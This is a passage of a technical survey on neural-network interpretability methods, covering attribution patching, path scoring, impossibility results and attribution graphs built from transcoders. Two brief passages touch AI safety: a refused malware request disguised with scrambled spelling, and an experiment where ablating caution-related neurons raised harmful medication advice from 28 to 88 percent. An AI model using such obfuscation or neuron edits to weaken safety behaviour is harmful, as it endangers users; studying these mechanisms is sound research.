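All of these methods are approximations except Guided-AP's exact patches, and a sensible procedure uses each where it needs the least compute. Zhang and Wang recommend screening, flagging and then correcting. A final check by patching should follow.

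1. Screen. Score every node or edge with attribution patching, averaged over several pairs of prompts. A second backward pass, on the reference input, is a cheap safeguard. In the four-node example, the scores of −2 and 6 for a disagree so strongly that neither can be right for the whole patch.

2. Flag. Mark the nodes whose two scores disagree or whose reliability score is high. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89 percent of the estimates that were off by more than half, but nearly two thirds of the flagged estimates were false alarms. Whole residual streams, the first MLP and heads with saturated attention deserve suspicion in any case.

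3. Correct. Apply several correction steps, or integrated gradients over the node's own activation, to the flagged nodes. The reliability score already contains the one-step correction, so flagging saves compute only when the remedy is more expensive than that.

4. Verify. Exactly patch the nodes with the highest corrected scores, along with a random sample of those with low scores.

The random sample matters because exact patches of the listed candidates can expose false positives, but not important nodes whose low scores kept them off the list. Nanda considers such misses the more serious error for this reason. If 300 randomly chosen low-scoring nodes all have negligible effects, a researcher can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 1 percent of the low-scoring nodes matter. The researcher can also use this sample to calculate the median error for Guided-AP.

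The workflow still depends on the reference input. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tries to do without one by looking for directions that the gradients of a model's weights share across paraphrases of the same prompt. In GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, its rankings were about as good as or better than those of EAP and its variants, but the paper does not test larger models.

Patching single nodes exactly also doesn't show whether the chosen nodes can produce the behaviour together. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory patching, which tests nodes one at a time to suggest a circuit, from confirmatory patching, which changes many nodes at once to test that circuit. Gradient estimates can replace most of the exploratory runs but not the confirmatory ones, because a linear estimate holds everything else fixed.

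## Scoring whole paths from input to output

A node or edge score is a total over every path that runs through that node or edge, so strong paths of opposite sign can cancel without leaving a trace. A small linear network shows how completely this can happen:

- p = x and q = −x
- m = p + q
- r = m and s = −m
- y = r + s

When x goes from 0 to 1, every node and every edge in this network has a total effect of 0 on y. One has to score whole paths to see that each of the four paths from x to y contributes. The path through p and r and the path through q and s contribute 1 each, while the other two contribute −1 each.

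### The contribution of a path

Because the gradient is a sum over paths, integrated gradients also splits into one term per path:

contribution of a path = (original input − reference input) × (average of the product of slopes along the path)

In the four-node example, with x = 2 and reference x = 0, the two paths score 6 and −4.

| Path | Product of slopes for x below 1 | Product of slopes for x above 1 | Average | Contribution |
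|---|---|---|---|---|
| x → a → y | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| x → a → b → y | 0 | −4 | −2 | −4 |

The contributions add up to the output of 2.

Adding up the scores of all the paths that start at an input gives that input's integrated gradients score. Adding up the scores of all the paths through a hidden node gives the node's conductance, which Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan introduced in 2018. Here node a has a conductance of 6 − 4 = 2, and node b has a conductance of −4.

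Conductance also avoids the error that EAP-IG over inputs makes when the output is b². It multiplies the slope at each point by b's rate of change there, which gives b the correct score of 1.

### Influence paths in language models

*Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models* (Lu, Mardziel and colleagues, 2020) used this formula to study grammar. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a sentence one word at a time and carries information forward in memory cells. After a phrase like "the boys behind the tree", the network should prefer "run" to "runs". The output measure was the score of the right verb form minus the score of the wrong one. The researchers made the reference input by replacing the subject's embedding with the midpoint between the embeddings of its singular and plural forms, so that it differed from the original only in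 the subject's number.

The same path carried the largest positive contribution in every type of sentence. It enters the memory cells of the second layer at the subject and stays there until the verb. In the simplest sentences, which have 16 paths, it carried 33 to 47 percent of the positive contribution. In the longest, which have 41,561, it still carried 3 to 7 percent. Within this path, two of the layer's 650 neurons consistently contributed most, and earlier researchers had found the same two by removing neurons. A noun of the opposite number between subject and verb contributed negatively along an equivalent path of its own, without weakening the subject's path.

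To test the path, Lu, Mardziel and colleagues set parts of the network to their average values. In sentences with one noun between subject and verb, the full model chose the right verb form 87 percent of the time. With only the subject's path active, it was right 70 percent of the time, and with only that path disabled, 51 percent. Disabling the path from the other noun instead raised accuracy to 93 percent. The subject's path is therefore important, but alone it restores only about half of the model's advantage over guessing. Disabling it also blocks every other path through the same nodes, so the drop to chance is less surprising.

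Listing all paths is impractical in a transformer. *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) therefore scores patterns, each of which names a few nodes in order and stands for every path that visits them. The search starts with only an input word and the output, then adds one node per layer, each time choosing the node that keeps the most influence. In the resulting patterns, 75.4 percent of the steps between layers used skip connections and the rest used attention heads, so attention weights alone would miss most of the route.

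The search is greedy, so it can miss the strongest path. If a node's onward paths are strong but cancel each other out, the node's net influence is small and the search skips it.

### Completeness at every level

*Complete Path Contribution*, the method of Liu and colleagues, uses the same formula as influence paths. They add a definition for groups of paths, an exact search and a study of how paths cancel. The contribution of any part of a network is the sum of the contributions of all paths that stay within that part. The group scores therefore have the same total however those paths are divided, as long as each path belongs to exactly one group.

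Scores can be compared between levels because the output difference splits exactly into the contributions of one layer's neurons, each neuron's contribution into those of its outgoing edges, and each edge's contribution into those of the full paths through it. If the positive and negative parts grow from one level to the next while the total stays the same, the finer level has revealed contributions that cancelled out at the coarser one. Scoring a part of the network takes only one backward pass per integration step, with the gradient blocked outside that part.

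### Searching for the strongest paths

The search for the strongest paths builds them up from the input, starting with the most promising. It needs an upper bound on how large any completion of a partial path could be:

1. At each integration step, work backwards from the output and record, for every node, the largest product of slopes on any route from there to the output, ignoring signs.
2. For a partial path, multiply the size of its own product at each step by the recorded value for its last node. Add up the results over all steps, weighted by the change in the input that each step covers. No completion of this partial path can have a larger contribution.
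3. Keep all partial paths in a queue ordered by their bounds. Take out the one with the highest bound, extend it by one node in every possible way and put the results back. A complete path goes into the queue with its exact score in place of a bound.
4. When a complete path reaches the front of the queue, report it. Nothing left in the queue can beat it.

In the four-node example, we can use two integration steps, at x = 0.5 and x = 1.5, each covering a change of 1 in x. The strongest route from a to y has a size of 3 at x = 0.5, where b is off, and 4 at x = 1.5, where b is on. The bound for x → a is therefore 3 + 4 = 7. Extending it gives the complete path x → a → y, which scores 6, and the partial path x → a → b, whose bound is 0 + 4 = 4. Since 6 exceeds 4, the search can report x → a → y without scoring the path through b.

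Keeping a separate bound for each step gives a tighter total. A single bound for both steps would have to be 4, the larger value, which gives a total of 8 instead of 7. Over many layers, the looser total would make the search explore far more partial paths.

Liu and colleagues ran the search on a network with 12 layers of 128 neurons that classifies handwritten digits. It found the 100,000 strongest of about 10²⁸ paths in 11 minutes on a laptop. But this run needed 80 gigabytes of memory, and the search is not guaranteed to be fast in the worst case. Du and colleagues had earlier found the single strongest path exactly, but only for plain gradients at one input.

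Greedy methods do much worse. In a three-layer network, a search that kept only the strongest neurons in each layer had to list about 10,000 times as many paths as requested before it found all the top ones.

Liu and colleagues also report that less than 0.1 percent of the paths in that three-layer network account for half of the output, compared with about 1 percent of the edges and nearly 10 percent of the neurons in a layer. They conclude that the computation is sparser at the level of paths. That is true of the percentages, but the network has about 1.6 billion paths, so 0.1 percent is 1.6 million paths, while 10 percent of a layer is about 13 neurons. A list of paths can therefore be more precise without being shorter or easier to understand.

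### Cancelling paths in image networks and a model of the retina

Other neurons also have paths that cancel, like the digit neuron described earlier, whose 16,384 paths nearly cancel on images of a 3. Liu and colleagues measured this cancellation by dividing the total size of each neuron's positive and negative parts by the size of its net contribution, for all 128 neurons in the first layer and all 100 combinations of a digit and an output score. The ratio was about three times as high when they split contributions into full paths as when they split them into edges, and networks trained from three random starting points gave nearly the same result. Some neurons with small contributions had strong paths that cancelled, while others had only weak paths, a difference that neuron scores don't show.

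For a larger network, they used ViT-B/16, a transformer that classifies photographs. They chose two blocks and sorted the paths by whether each one passed through an attention head or bypassed the heads in each block, rather than following single neurons. For pictures of pill bottles, paths through a head in both blocks 3 and 9 had a small total contribution, made up of positive and negative parts that partly cancelled. The pattern of these parts changed sign from one picture to another. They do not claim to know what the patterns mean, so the experiment mainly shows that the method can run on a transformer.

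The clearest results come from a small network trained to predict how cells in a mouse retina respond to films of natural scenes. It has two hidden layers of 16 channels each, so each cell's response is a sum over 256 paths between channels. In the cell examined most closely, the strongest inhibitory paths ran into the same second-layer channels as the strongest excitatory paths and became active at the same moments. This suggests that inhibition sharpens a burst of firing rather than suppressing the cell constantly. At one peak in firing, three of the 256 paths reproduced the cell's sensitivity to the image with a correlation of 0.95.

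Across all 36 cells, the positive and negative parts together were typically 6.2 times as large as the net output. Cells that respond to increases in light shared similar groups of paths, as did cells that respond to decreases, but the two types were less similar to each other. This difference is encouraging because the path analysis did not use the cell types. But the network's predictions had a median correlation of only 0.42 with the recorded responses, so the paths describe the model better than the retina.

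### Comparison with path patching and Shapley values

Path patching measures a path's effect while the other paths carry fixed values, and the result can depend on those values. Liu and colleagues show this with a toy network that computes u + v − u × v, where a hidden node c computes the product. The table gives the scores when u and v both go from 0 to 1, which raises the output from 0 to 1.

| Path | Path contribution | Patching, other paths on the original input | Patching, other paths on the reference | Shapley value |
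|---|---|---|---|---|
| u → output | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| u → c → output | −½ | −1 | 0 | −½ |
| v → c → output | −½ | −1 | 0 | −½ |
| v → output | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Removing either path through c removes the whole product, so patching each path while the other paths stay on the original input counts the product twice. When the other paths are on the reference instead, one factor is always 0, so patching never counts the product. The Shapley value averages over every combination of the other paths. Path contribution gives the same answer here with far less computation.

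The agreement depends on the function. If the output were u × v², path contribution would give ⅓ to u and ⅔ to v, while Shapley values would give each ½. Both divisions add up to 1, and neither is obviously right.

In the digit network, Liu and colleagues patched the 100 strongest paths through one neuron under 3,001 settings of the other neurons in its layer. Each path's contribution was usually near the middle of its patching effects. They argue that their method is safer than patching because it adds up small steps, whereas a single large patch can push a network outside its normal range. But the steps pass through blends of two inputs, such as a half-darkened digit, which may not be normal inputs either.

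### Paths for single skills

In *Skill Path*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for paths in GPT-2 small that carry out a single language skill. A circuit found for one skill from ordinary text tends to include parts of circuits for the other skills the text requires.

To separate paths that meet at an MLP, they split its output into a part for each input and a remainder:

MLP(u + v) = MLP(u) + MLP(v) + remainder

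The equation is exact because the remainder is defined as whatever the separate parts leave out of the output. For example, suppose the MLP were b's function, max(0, z − 1), and u and v were both 1. The output would be 1 and each separate part would be 0, so the remainder would be 1. The skill paths omit the remainders, so they can miss effects that arise only when inputs combine.

They then ran an automated circuit search on three versions of each text: the original, one that removes the skill but keeps other background information, and one that keeps only the last token. A path's score is the share of samples in which it appears in the original's circuit but in neither of the others, so the score doesn't measure how much the path contributes.

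The three skills were attending to the previous token, induction, and learning a pattern from examples in the prompt. Removing the 325 to 622 paths for a skill reduced agreement with the model's original output to 8 percent or less, while removing 500 random paths left it at 18 to 30 percent. The selected paths clearly matter more than random ones, but removing the paths for a different skill reduced agreement just as much. For example, removing the induction paths reduced agreement to 0 on text that tested the previous-token skill. The test therefore does not show that each set of paths is specific to its skill.

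Overlap between the sets provides better evidence. With the same circuit search, 74 percent of the edges in the induction paths also appeared in the previous-token paths, compared with 19 percent for the ordinary circuits. The skill of judging which of two years is later shared 68 percent of its edges with the previous-token paths but only 13 percent with the induction paths. Chen, Yang and colleagues conclude that complex skills contain simpler ones, but the share of previous-token edges that appear in the induction paths would be more relevant to that claim. They tested only GPT-2 small, and the computation their search requires grows with the square of the number of components.

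### What completeness does not guarantee

Completeness guarantees that nothing is missing from the total and nothing is counted twice, but it does not determine how the total is divided among the paths. In the four-node example, giving 2 to the direct path and 0 to the path through b would also be complete.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a stronger limit for scores of input features. They ask whether a score can reveal how the output behaves when one feature moves slightly from its current value, for instance whether it rises or falls. The theorem has four premises:

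1. Completeness. The scores add up to the output minus its average over the reference inputs.
2. Linearity. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.
3. A reference outside the neighbourhood. The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and at least some of the reference inputs lie beyond the small range in question.
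4. A flexible class of models. For any behaviour inside that range, the class includes models that behave this way there and follow any suitable pattern of straight lines outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy this.

Integrated gradients and the common form of Shapley values for inputs satisfy the first two premises. By the theorem, if someone uses a feature's score to decide between two possible local behaviours, the probabilities of correctly identifying each one add up to at most 1 in the worst case, which is no better than tossing a coin.

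The proof uses models that are sums of separate functions, one for each feature. For these models, the first two premises imply that a feature's score equals its function's current value minus that function's average value at the reference. Any score is therefore compatible with any local behaviour, because changing the function outside the small range can change the average without affecting the behaviour inside it.

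Splitting the score into paths does not avoid the problem. Suppose we replace b in the four-node example with min(a, 1), which rises with a until it reaches 1 and then stays there. At x = 2, this leaves b at 1, the output at 2 and the two path scores at 6 and −4. But a small increase in x now raises the output at a rate of 3, whereas in the original network it lowers the output at a rate of 1.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and attribution methods may do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, with ten networks for each. Integrated gradients and Shapley values performed close to random guessing in almost all of the experiments. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image tests scored single pixels, which may be too small to matter for any method.

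A more convincing reply is that these scores explain a difference from a reference. In both versions of the four-node example, moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output by 2, so a score of 2 is correct. The theorem is an objection only to using the scores to predict the effect of a small change, or to concluding from a score near 0 that a feature has no influence. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers drew this second conclusion about rules for admitting patients.

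The gradient directly measures how the output responds to a sufficiently small change in a feature. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and running the model again. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs would give a better than 90 percent chance of detecting whether a model responds to any of ten features, with no false alarms, provided the output cannot change too steeply.

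### The reference and the size of the network

Path scores depend on the reference, as direct effects do. In the digit network, Liu and colleagues compared a black reference image with grey, white and average images. The lists of strongest paths generally overlapped by more than 80 percent, and most paths kept their sign. On a few images nearly all the signs reversed, because the neuron's activation on the image lay between its activations on the two references.

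Network size is the more serious limit. The exact search has worked on networks with 128 neurons per layer, but nobody in this line of work has yet run it on a language model. Storing the slopes between two layers of neurons in GPT-2 small would take 2.5 terabytes. Computing the slopes as needed would save memory but take more time. Using whole attention heads as nodes reduces the number of paths but makes a tight upper bound harder to find, because each head contains many values with different effects.

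## Building an attribution graph from a replacement model

A language model has too many neurons to score every path, and many of them are hard to interpret. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) reduced both problems by replacing the neurons with learned features, of which only a hundred or so are active at each token. They then built an attribution graph for each prompt by scoring the connections between its active features. They developed the method at Anthropic on an 18-layer research model and also applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Dunefsky and colleagues published an earlier version of the core calculation in 2024.

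### Training a cross-layer transcoder

A transcoder is a network trained to produce an MLP's output from the MLP's input. Its units, called features, far outnumber the MLP's, but training penalises it for using more than a few at once. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation.

In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer but has a separate decoder vector for the MLP in that layer and in every later layer. If x_l is the stream at layer l, the feature activations a_l and the reconstructed MLP output ŷ_l are:

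a_l = JumpReLU(E_l x_l)

ŷ_l = D_{1→l} a₁ + D_{2→l} a₂ + … + D_{l→l} a_l

E and D are the learned encoder and decoder matrices. JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and sets it to 0 otherwise. Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ_l and the real MLP output, summed over layers, plus the penalty for active features.

The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent. A transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active per token, but its error was higher, at 21.7 percent.

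### From the transcoder to a local replacement model

Substituting the transcoder for all the MLPs gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in about 50 percent of cases. These cases were harder than ordinary text because Ameisen and colleagues tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence. Still, errors accumulate because small errors in early layers change the inputs of later ones.

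A model that disagrees with the original so often is a poor basis for explaining any particular answer. For each prompt, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and save its activations.
2. Add an error node for each MLP at each token position, equal to the real output minus the transcoder's reconstruction.
3. Freeze the attention patterns and the divisors in the normalisations.

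The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. This agreement is not evidence that the transcoder is accurate, because even if the transcoder always output 0, the error nodes would supply the full MLP output.

### Calculating the edges

The graph has four kinds of node: the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the active features at each position, the error nodes and the output logits. After freezing, the only nonlinear steps left are the features' own thresholds, so each node adds a fixed amount to the input of each later feature:

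edge from s to t = a_s × w_{s→t}

Here a_s is the activation of the source feature s, and w_{s→t} is the amount by which the input of t rises for each unit of s. This weight adds up every route from s to t through skip connections and frozen attention heads:

w_{s→t} = Σ_l d_{s,l} · J_l e_t

The sum covers the layers that s writes to before t reads the stream. The decoder vector of s for layer l is d_{s,l}, the encoder vector of t is e_t, and the matrix J_l describes how the frozen network carries a signal from one to the other. One backward pass from t gives all its incoming edges, so a graph needs about one pass per active feature.

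A feature's incoming edges add up to its input before the threshold, apart from biases. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026), which adapts the method to image generators, collects the biases into one constant per feature, so the edges sum exactly to the input minus that constant.

In the four-node example at x = 2, the edge from a to b is 2 × 1 = 2, and adding b's bias of −1 brings b's input to 1. The edges into y are again 6 from a and −4 from b. Each edge represents only a direct connection, so a's effect on y through b appears as two edges, one from a to b and one from b to y.

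### Influence through all paths

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which nodes to keep, Ameisen and colleagues measure how strongly each one influences the output through all paths together. They take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total for all edges into the same node, so that each node's incoming shares add up to 1. If A is the matrix of these shares, with one row per target and one column per source, then A² contains the products along all two-step paths, A³ those along all three-step paths, and so on. The influence matrix adds them up:

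B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Here I is the identity matrix. The formula on the right gives the whole sum without listing any paths. In the four-node example, if we ignore b's bias, a supplies all of b's input, and the shares into y are 6/10 and 4/10.

| Source | One step to y | Two steps to y | Influence on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 | 1 |
| b | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

An influence of 1 means that every path to the output passes through a, but a's total effect can still be small because the absolute values hide cancellation. At x = 4, the edges into y are 12 and −12, so the output is 0, but a still has an influence of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Researchers can therefore use influence to choose which nodes to keep, but they need the signed edges to find out what those nodes do.

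### Pruning and the two graph scores

Pruning ranks the nodes by their influence on the output and keeps the highest-ranked nodes that together account for about 80 percent of the total influence. The remaining edges are then pruned the same way, with a threshold of 98 percent. This usually leaves about 10 percent of the nodes and 0.2 percent of the edges. Ameisen and colleagues chose both thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary.

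Two scores measure how much of the computation a graph accounts for. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt's tokens rather than from error nodes. The graph completeness score is the average share of a node's input that comes from tokens and features, with more weight on influential nodes. Suppose every node gets 80 percent of its input from tokens and features, and every path from a token to the output has three steps. The graph completeness score is then 0.8, but the replacement score is 0.8³, or about 0.51, because errors enter at every step.

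Pruned nodes also count as errors, so a smaller graph has a lower score. The table shows this for one prompt, in which the model completes the acronym of an invented organisation.

| Influence kept in pruning | Nodes | Graph completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90 percent | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80 percent (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70 percent | 27 | 0.58 |

Researchers usually simplify the pruned graph further by grouping similar features by hand into "supernodes". For example, three features respond to the word "Digital" in different contexts, but in an acronym they all promote the letter D. Researchers also deliberately left necessary but uninteresting features, such as one that recognises a maths problem, out of the final diagrams, which nobody scored.

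### How a graph explains an addition

When Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59, the attribution graph divides into parallel routes. One route tracks the last digits, with a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" leading to features for sums ending in 5. Other routes estimate the size of the sum, and the routes then combine to give 95.

The intermediate feature for 6 and 9 is there because a feature only adds up its inputs and applies a threshold. A single feature that took the two numbers directly and detected every sum of 5 would have to be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its combined input across those two sums equals its combined input across 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because the same four numbers appear in the same positions. If 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both put the feature above its threshold, at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 must as well, so the feature would also respond to a sum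 of 4 or 6.

To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the features for the final 6 in 36. The model then answered 98, keeping the correct tens digit but changing the ones digit as if it had added 9 and 9. Reversing the features for the final 9 gave 91, though the same reasoning would give 92. The two routes are therefore largely separate, but the graph does not predict exactly what happens when one fails.

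### Testing the graph against the original model

Intervening on a cross-layer feature by changing each layer's output in turn could count the same effect twice, because the feature writes to several layers and, in the original model, each layer's output partly determines the next. To avoid this, Ameisen and colleagues calculate the changed MLP outputs once, hold them fixed over a chosen range of layers, and let only the later layers respond.

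In a test on 20 prompts, every feature was removed in turn. A feature's influence score predicted the effect of its removal on the output better than its activation or its direct edge to the output did. For pairs of features, the rank correlation between influence and the measured effect of one on the other was 0.72. However, with attention patterns frozen, an intervention is almost certain to confirm a direct edge, because the edge describes a linear effect that the intervention reproduces. Some of the agreement therefore comes from pairs joined by a direct edge.

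A stricter test makes the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, then compares the effects layer by layer. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The disagreement grew over later layers and was much worse for the size of the change than for its direction. Larger transcoders did not help and made the sizes less accurate. The researchers suspect frozen normalisation is responsible, because the original model rescales the stream after a change and the local replacement model doesn't.

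The interventions in the case studies are less demanding tests because they change whole groups of features, use the range of layers that has the largest effect, and check mainly whether the output moves in the expected direction. Some also require unnaturally large changes to have much effect. For example, reversing one feature that promotes the letter A in an acronym had little effect until the researchers multiplied its activation by −5. These tests are much better evidence for the broad routes in a graph than for the values of its edges.

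### Explaining a substitute

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that an attribution graph directly explains only the transcoder, and explains the original model only if the two work alike. They compare this to a biologist studying one species to understand another. Matching outputs can't show that the two work alike, because different mechanisms can produce the same output.

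For example, given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer shows features for Copenhagen and Denmark that strengthen one another over several layers. The cross-layer graph omits this chain because one early feature can write to all of those layers directly. If the original model contains the chain, the simpler cross-layer graph misrepresents how the model works.

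The main reply is that researchers measure the effects of interventions in the original model. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph included features for Texas. When they replaced these with features for California, the original model answered "Sacramento". A graph that described the wrong mechanism would probably have failed this test. Šekrst and Geld accept that this reply reduces the problem but point out that the features still belong to the transcoder.

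The features' labels need testing too. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that a network may not use a feature even if a description predicts well when the feature is active. Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled some addition features when they had only ordinary text as evidence, and corrected the labels after seeing how the features responded to every pair of numbers below 100. Features can also be narrower than their labels. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed 12 prompts with the word "during", but no single feature was active on all 12.

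### What the graph leaves out

Error nodes have no incoming edges, so tracing backwards stops when it reaches one. In one case, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused when a user asked for malicious software using scrambled spelling and capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had led to the refusal. Better transcoders should leave smaller errors, but transcoders are least accurate on unusual text like this. Researchers can still use the replacement and graph completeness scores to detect when errors dominate.

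The graph also omits inactive features, although what keeps a feature off can decide the model's output. Haiku has features for declining to answer, which other features suppress when the model recognises a name. Explaining why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan requires knowing what suppressed the declining features. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". This method works if researchers already suspect what to compare. Once they have chosen an inactive feature, its incoming edges show what holds it below its threshold.

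A third limit is that each graph describes one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues also calculated "virtual weights", which are the same for every prompt, by multiplying one feature's decoder vectors by another's encoder vector. Many of the largest virtual weights connect features that are never active together, so they have no effect in practice. Weighting each connection by how often its two features are active together removes many of these, but it also hides cases where one feature reliably switches another off.

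### Attribution through queries and keys

Freezing attention causes the most serious omission. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph for this prompt has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output but does not show why the model attended to that word. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts for which this omission made their graphs essentially useless.

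Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to the attention patterns. A head's queries and keys are linear functions of the residual stream. If we write the stream at the query and key positions as sums of features, the head's attention score before the softmax becomes a sum over pairs:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢ · W kⱼ

Here qᵢ is the part of the stream that feature i contributes at the query position, kⱼ is the part that feature j contributes at the key position, and W combines the head's query and key matrices. Biases and reconstruction errors add more terms. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs, which the researchers sort by size.

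Researchers also need to know which attention heads carry each edge. The number of possible chains of heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training a sparse autoencoder, which resembles a transcoder but reconstructs an activation from itself, on the residual stream at every layer. Edges then join only neighbouring layers, so each path along an edge passes through at most one head, and the edge's score splits into one term per head. The disadvantage is that steps through the MLPs, which transcoders made linear, are now nonlinear, so their scores may hold only very close to the given prompt.

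In the Sally example, the important heads respond to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Earlier heads attend from "Sally" to the title "Aunt" and so mark "Sally" as the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features in the keys of the important heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted other typical names for aunts. This required intervening on between 3 and 10 percent of all heads. When the researchers froze the attention of the other heads, they needed to intervene on less than half as many, probably because the other heads normally compensate.

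A second example shows a mechanism that the original graphs could not have revealed. The model answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. In both cases, attention heads carry information from "banana" to the colour word, but some heads attend to "banana" when the colour fits and others when it doesn't. Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in the heads' queries changed the answer from yes to no.

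The method explains attention scores better than it explains attention patterns. The softmax normalizes scores across positions, so a head may attend to one word because the scores of all the others are low. The calculation gives the scores for every position, but a researcher still has to find the decisive ones by hand.

### Simpler transcoders and raw neurons

A per-layer transcoder writes only to its own layer, which makes it easier to train and closer to the structure of the original model. Ameisen and colleagues compared the two types at 10 million features each. The table gives the path length for one prompt and the scores for another.

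| | Cross-layer | Per-layer |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Graph completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |

The completeness scores are close, so the features account for similar shares of each node's input. The replacement score is probably lower because the paths are longer, so errors can enter at more steps. A cross-layer transcoder also has many more parameters for the same number of features. When trained with the same amount of compute, it did better on some measures and about equally well on others.

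The third option is to use the model's own neurons, which need no training and leave no reconstruction error. Single neurons did clearly worse than either kind of transcoder in the Anthropic tests, where the researchers set weakly active neurons to 0. But Arora and colleagues report that in their own earlier work, circuits of MLP neurons were about as small as circuits of sparse autoencoder features. They calculated their edges with RelP. The two comparisons used different scoring methods and different alternatives to neurons, so they don't directly contradict each other.

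ADAG, the system that Arora and colleagues built on these neuron graphs, also automates the grouping and labelling that others do by hand. For each neuron, it lists how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely output. To compare two neurons, it calculates their similarity on each list, sets negative values to 0 and takes the harmonic mean of the two results. If two neurons have an input similarity of 0.9 but an output similarity of −0.5, their combined similarity is 0, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.2. This makes ADAG less likely to group neurons with opposite effects. With 16 groups, 0.1 percent of pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects, compared with 14.4 percent for a standard clustering method.

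Language models then propose labels for each group, and a second model predicts the group's scores from each label. On eight groups from one circuit, the automatic labels described inputs about as accurately as an expert's labels (average correlation of 0.77 versus 0.78) and described outputs more accurately (0.81 versus 0.65).

On the Dallas question, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5 percent. Removing the group that ADAG labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced that probability to 52.7 percent and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1 percent. Removing a group for capital cities made the model answer "Texas" instead.

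Arora and colleagues also studied a prompt that sometimes gets the same model to recommend taking five leftover pills at once. The model gave harmful advice in 28 percent of its answers, which rose to 88 percent when they removed 13 neurons that respond to the word "pills" and seem to trigger caution. Doubling the activations of 23 neurons that respond to "ridiculous" raised it to 90 percent. The two interventions also increased the share of incoherent answers from 5 percent to 21 and 13 percent, respectively, so they did some general damage to the model.

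### Open tools and their scores

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library for making attribution graphs, with an interactive viewer on the website Neuronpedia. The first studies with it used two small models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. The library needs a trained transcoder, and training it is the step that takes the most compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on one H100 graphics card, and that one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,800 hours.

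Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) provide open software for this training in *CLT-Forge*. They trained a transcoder with about a million features for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100s. Compression reduced the storage needed for the model's activations from about 20 terabytes to about 4. For GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, they report replacement scores of about 0.8 and graph completeness scores of about 0.95. These are higher than the 0.61 and 0.80 in the table above, but the models and prompts were different, so the scores do not show that the newer transcoders are better. When Draye and colleagues trained directly for a high replacement score, the results were unstable. Their graphs still treat attention as frozen.

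### Attribution graphs for image generation

Mazur and colleagues applied the method to FLUX.1[schnell], which turns random noise into an image in four steps. Its earlier blocks process the text and the image in separate streams that interact only through attention. The researchers trained one transcoder for each stream in each of these blocks, with the current step as an extra input. Each graph explains a single feature at one position and one step, and takes about 40 minutes to compute on one H100.

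Across 20 image features, sources in the text stream supplied an average of 89.9 percent of the attribution at the first step and 5.4 percent at the last. An intervention confirmed the shift. Suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2 percent of pictures, while suppressing them during the last two steps never removed it.

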